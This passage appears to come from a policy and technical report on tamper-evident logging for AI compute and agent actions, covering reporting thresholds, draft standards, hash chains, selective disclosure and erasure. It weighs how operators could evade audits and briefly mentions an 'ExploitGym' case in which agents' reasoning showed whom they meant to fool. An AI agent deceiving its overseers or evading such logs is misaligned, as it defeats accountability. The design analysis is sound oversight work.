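The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the 10,000-chip example facility for almost ten months at 40% utilisation.

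The order also covered computing clusters with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to 100,000 of the chips in the sample job. Their owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A regulator could have compared that capacity with the declared training runs, although both figures would have come from the operators.

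In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning these requirements into regular quarterly reports. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the revocation did not set a new reporting threshold.

The 10^26 figure still appears in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law uses it to decide which developers must publish safety information, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer near the threshold therefore has to add up the compute from jobs that may be months apart, which is difficult without a good internal log. But the law does not require developers to file the total with a regulator or make the log tamper-evident.

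### Standards for logs

Technical standards could supply much of the detail missing from the AI Act. If the EU formally recognises a European standard for this purpose, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have drafted a general standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. It sets out common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use with a risk management system, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The standard entered the final-draft stage on August 28, 2026, and was still at that stage in September, according to an ISO record cited by Zhao and colleagues.

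The European standards bodies plan to adopt the same text for use under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gave a planned publication date of June 14, 2027, less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply. The standards bodies are also preparing prEN 18229-1, whose first part deals with logging and which was awaiting approval in late September 2026. Zhao and colleagues could not read either draft, so their criticism of current guidance does not cover these two standards. Both could still require tamper-evidence or a second writer.

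A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident logs. The draft, *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), describes how AI agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. A working group published this version in September 2026. It is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

Under AIMS, an audit record must contain at least seven fields, including the action the agent requested. Zhao and colleagues point out that the required fields don't include the arguments that determine the action's effect. This is a serious omission for a compute log, because a record could meet the minimum by stating that an agent asked the scheduler to start a job, without giving the 64 chips or the 12 hours. AIMS is stricter about approvals and does not accept a click in the agent's own interface as authorisation by itself. It leaves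 each operator to define its own policy and compliance criteria.

Another IETF draft defines a hash-chained format for agent audit trails. Bindschaedler and colleagues criticise it for lacking Merkle batches, outside anchoring, any evaluation, and a way to disclose selected entries. An operator could add a witness and a disclosure scheme itself, but if two operators did so separately, a verifier might not be able to check both logs with the same software.

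The most mature guidance is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. Its audit information control, AU-9, requires an organisation to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. Optional additions include write-once storage, a repository on a physically separate system, cryptographic protection, and approval by two people before anyone moves or deletes records. Separate storage and cryptographic protection are part of the standard set of controls only for high-impact federal systems.

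These controls give little assurance to an outsider who doubts the organisation, because the organisation can choose both the separate system and the two people. NIST's newer work on AI doesn't yet fill this gap. Its July 2026 draft on public AI documentation, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for the approval step that decides whether an agent's request takes effect.

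### What a detailed log reveals

Storing logs costs little compared with AI chips. HardLog estimates that each machine produces at most about a gigabyte of system logs per day. At that rate, six months of logs would take up around 180 gigabytes per machine. Slower recording is also a small burden for jobs that last hours. The information that logs reveal is a greater concern than storage or speed.

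Even the short sample entry identifies k.lind, her project and the job she approved. A year of such entries would show her employer much of her working pattern, and would show a competitor which projects were receiving more chips. Logs of tool calls can reveal more, because they may contain customers' documents, passwords or private messages. For remote biometric systems, Article 12 requires a log that may include images of people's faces and the names of the staff who checked the matches. The Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but that notice alone does not stop a manager from using the log to monitor them.

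One response is to record less. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their recorder, partly because logging it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns and a model provider's contract may forbid it. This omission can deprive an investigator of important evidence. In the ExploitGym case, the agents' reasoning was the best evidence of whom they meant to fool. If its contract allows, an operator could store the reasoning for a short time under tighter access rules.

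A second writer can record less, since it is mainly there to check particular claims. Zhao and colleagues recommend that it keep only the fields needed for the check, with limits on access and retention. Checking chip-hours requires the chips, times and account, but not the agent's prompts. An investigator could then confirm how long a job ran but might not be able to tell why anyone started it.

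### Keeping only hashes outside

An operator can keep the contents of its log private and give outsiders only hashes. In Agent Flight Recorder, the log contains a hash of each event's contents and a few readable details, such as the tool's name and the time. The recorder encrypts the full contents and stores them separately. Only the root hash of each batch goes onto the blockchain, so the public cannot read even the tool names.

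Hashes do not always hide short or predictable entries. Suppose an outsider has the hash of a job's entry and knows everything in it except the number of chips, up to 10,000, and the length in whole hours, up to 720. That leaves 7.2 million possible entries, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in seconds and find the match. The usual solution is to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it and to store that number with the private contents, so that an outsider without the number cannot test guesses.

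The investigator gives up independent access to the evidence. A hash can confirm that an entry the operator produces is the original, but it cannot replace one that the operator has lost or refuses to provide. A licence could require the operator to deposit encrypted copies with a third party and arrange for someone else to hold the keys. This would protect against loss and refusal, but it would also create another place from which the data could leak.

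### Disclosing selected entries

An investigator may need to read three entries out of a thousand. Bindschaedler and colleagues make this possible by encrypting each event with its own key. The recorder starts from one master key and derives the others in two steps:

batch key = KDF(master key, batch number)

event key = KDF(batch key, event identifier)

A key derivation function (KDF) produces new keys from an old one but cannot feasibly be run backwards. The operator gives the investigator the three event keys. The investigator decrypts those events, checks their contents against the hashes in the log, and uses the Merkle proofs to confirm that the log included them. The three keys do not help to decrypt the other 997 events.

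This protection depends on which key the operator discloses. A court that obtained a batch key could read every event in that batch (100 in the researchers' main configuration), and a court that obtained the master key could read the entire log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme limits disclosure only when the audit is cooperative.

The investigator also has to know which events to request. In the researchers' synthetic tests, searches of structured fields for policy checks returned only relevant events, compared with 1.3% of plain text search results. But the outcome of a policy check is part of the encrypted contents, so an investigator without the keys would have to let the operator run the search, and a dishonest operator could leave out relevant results.

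Choosing events at random avoids this dependence but requires much more disclosure. If 10 of 1,000 events were false, opening three would give only a 3% chance of including a false one. A 95% chance would require opening about 260, and the investigator would still have to recognise the false event. For a compute audit, the tree of totals that Crosby and Wallach describe could be a better starting point, because an investigator can use it to find the largest jobs without seeing their contents. A zero-knowledge proof might eventually show that an event complied with a policy without opening it, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave that to future work.

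### Erasing content without breaking the chain

EU data-protection law gives people the right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. Deleting a whole entry from a hash chain would look like tampering, so the operator needs a way to remove the entry's content but keep its link in the chain.

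aiAuthZ, the gateway designed by Kodathala, can clear old content without breaking its chain because it computes each link from a hash of the content instead of the encrypted content itself. It also adds a record of each redaction to the chain. But it can clear only the copies it is able to change. An encrypted copy in a backup or on write-once storage would remain readable to anyone with the gateway's master key, and destroying that key would make every other entry unreadable too.

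Zhang's proposal to encrypt entries with separate keys solves the problem, because destroying a key makes every copy of its entry unreadable. Each key must be independent of the others. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying an event key would not erase the entry while the master key survived, since the operator could derive the event key again. A design that supports erasure would generate a random key for each entry and keep the keys in a small store outside the write-once log. The operator should destroy the random number used in hashing along with the key, or someone could still test guesses about the erased content.

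After erasure, the investigator can never recover the content. If the operator had encrypted the whole sample entry, the investigator could tell from the surviving hash that an entry had existed, but not that the job used 64 chips. If the operator had encrypted only the name, purpose and prompts, the chip count and times would still be readable, and the investigator could account for the job's 768 chip-hours. The investigator could no longer establish who requested the job, unless the authorisation server still had its record of the grant.

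An operator could also use privacy as a pretext for destroying evidence. The redaction record in aiAuthZ would show that data was erased, but not whether the erasure was justified. Before entries are due for erasure, a verifier could reduce this risk by comparing them with the second writer's record and signing the result. Later investigators could not repeat the comparison, so they would have to rely on the verifier's judgement. They also could not confirm that the operator had destroyed every copy of a key, so the person whose data was in the entry has to trust the operator to have done so.
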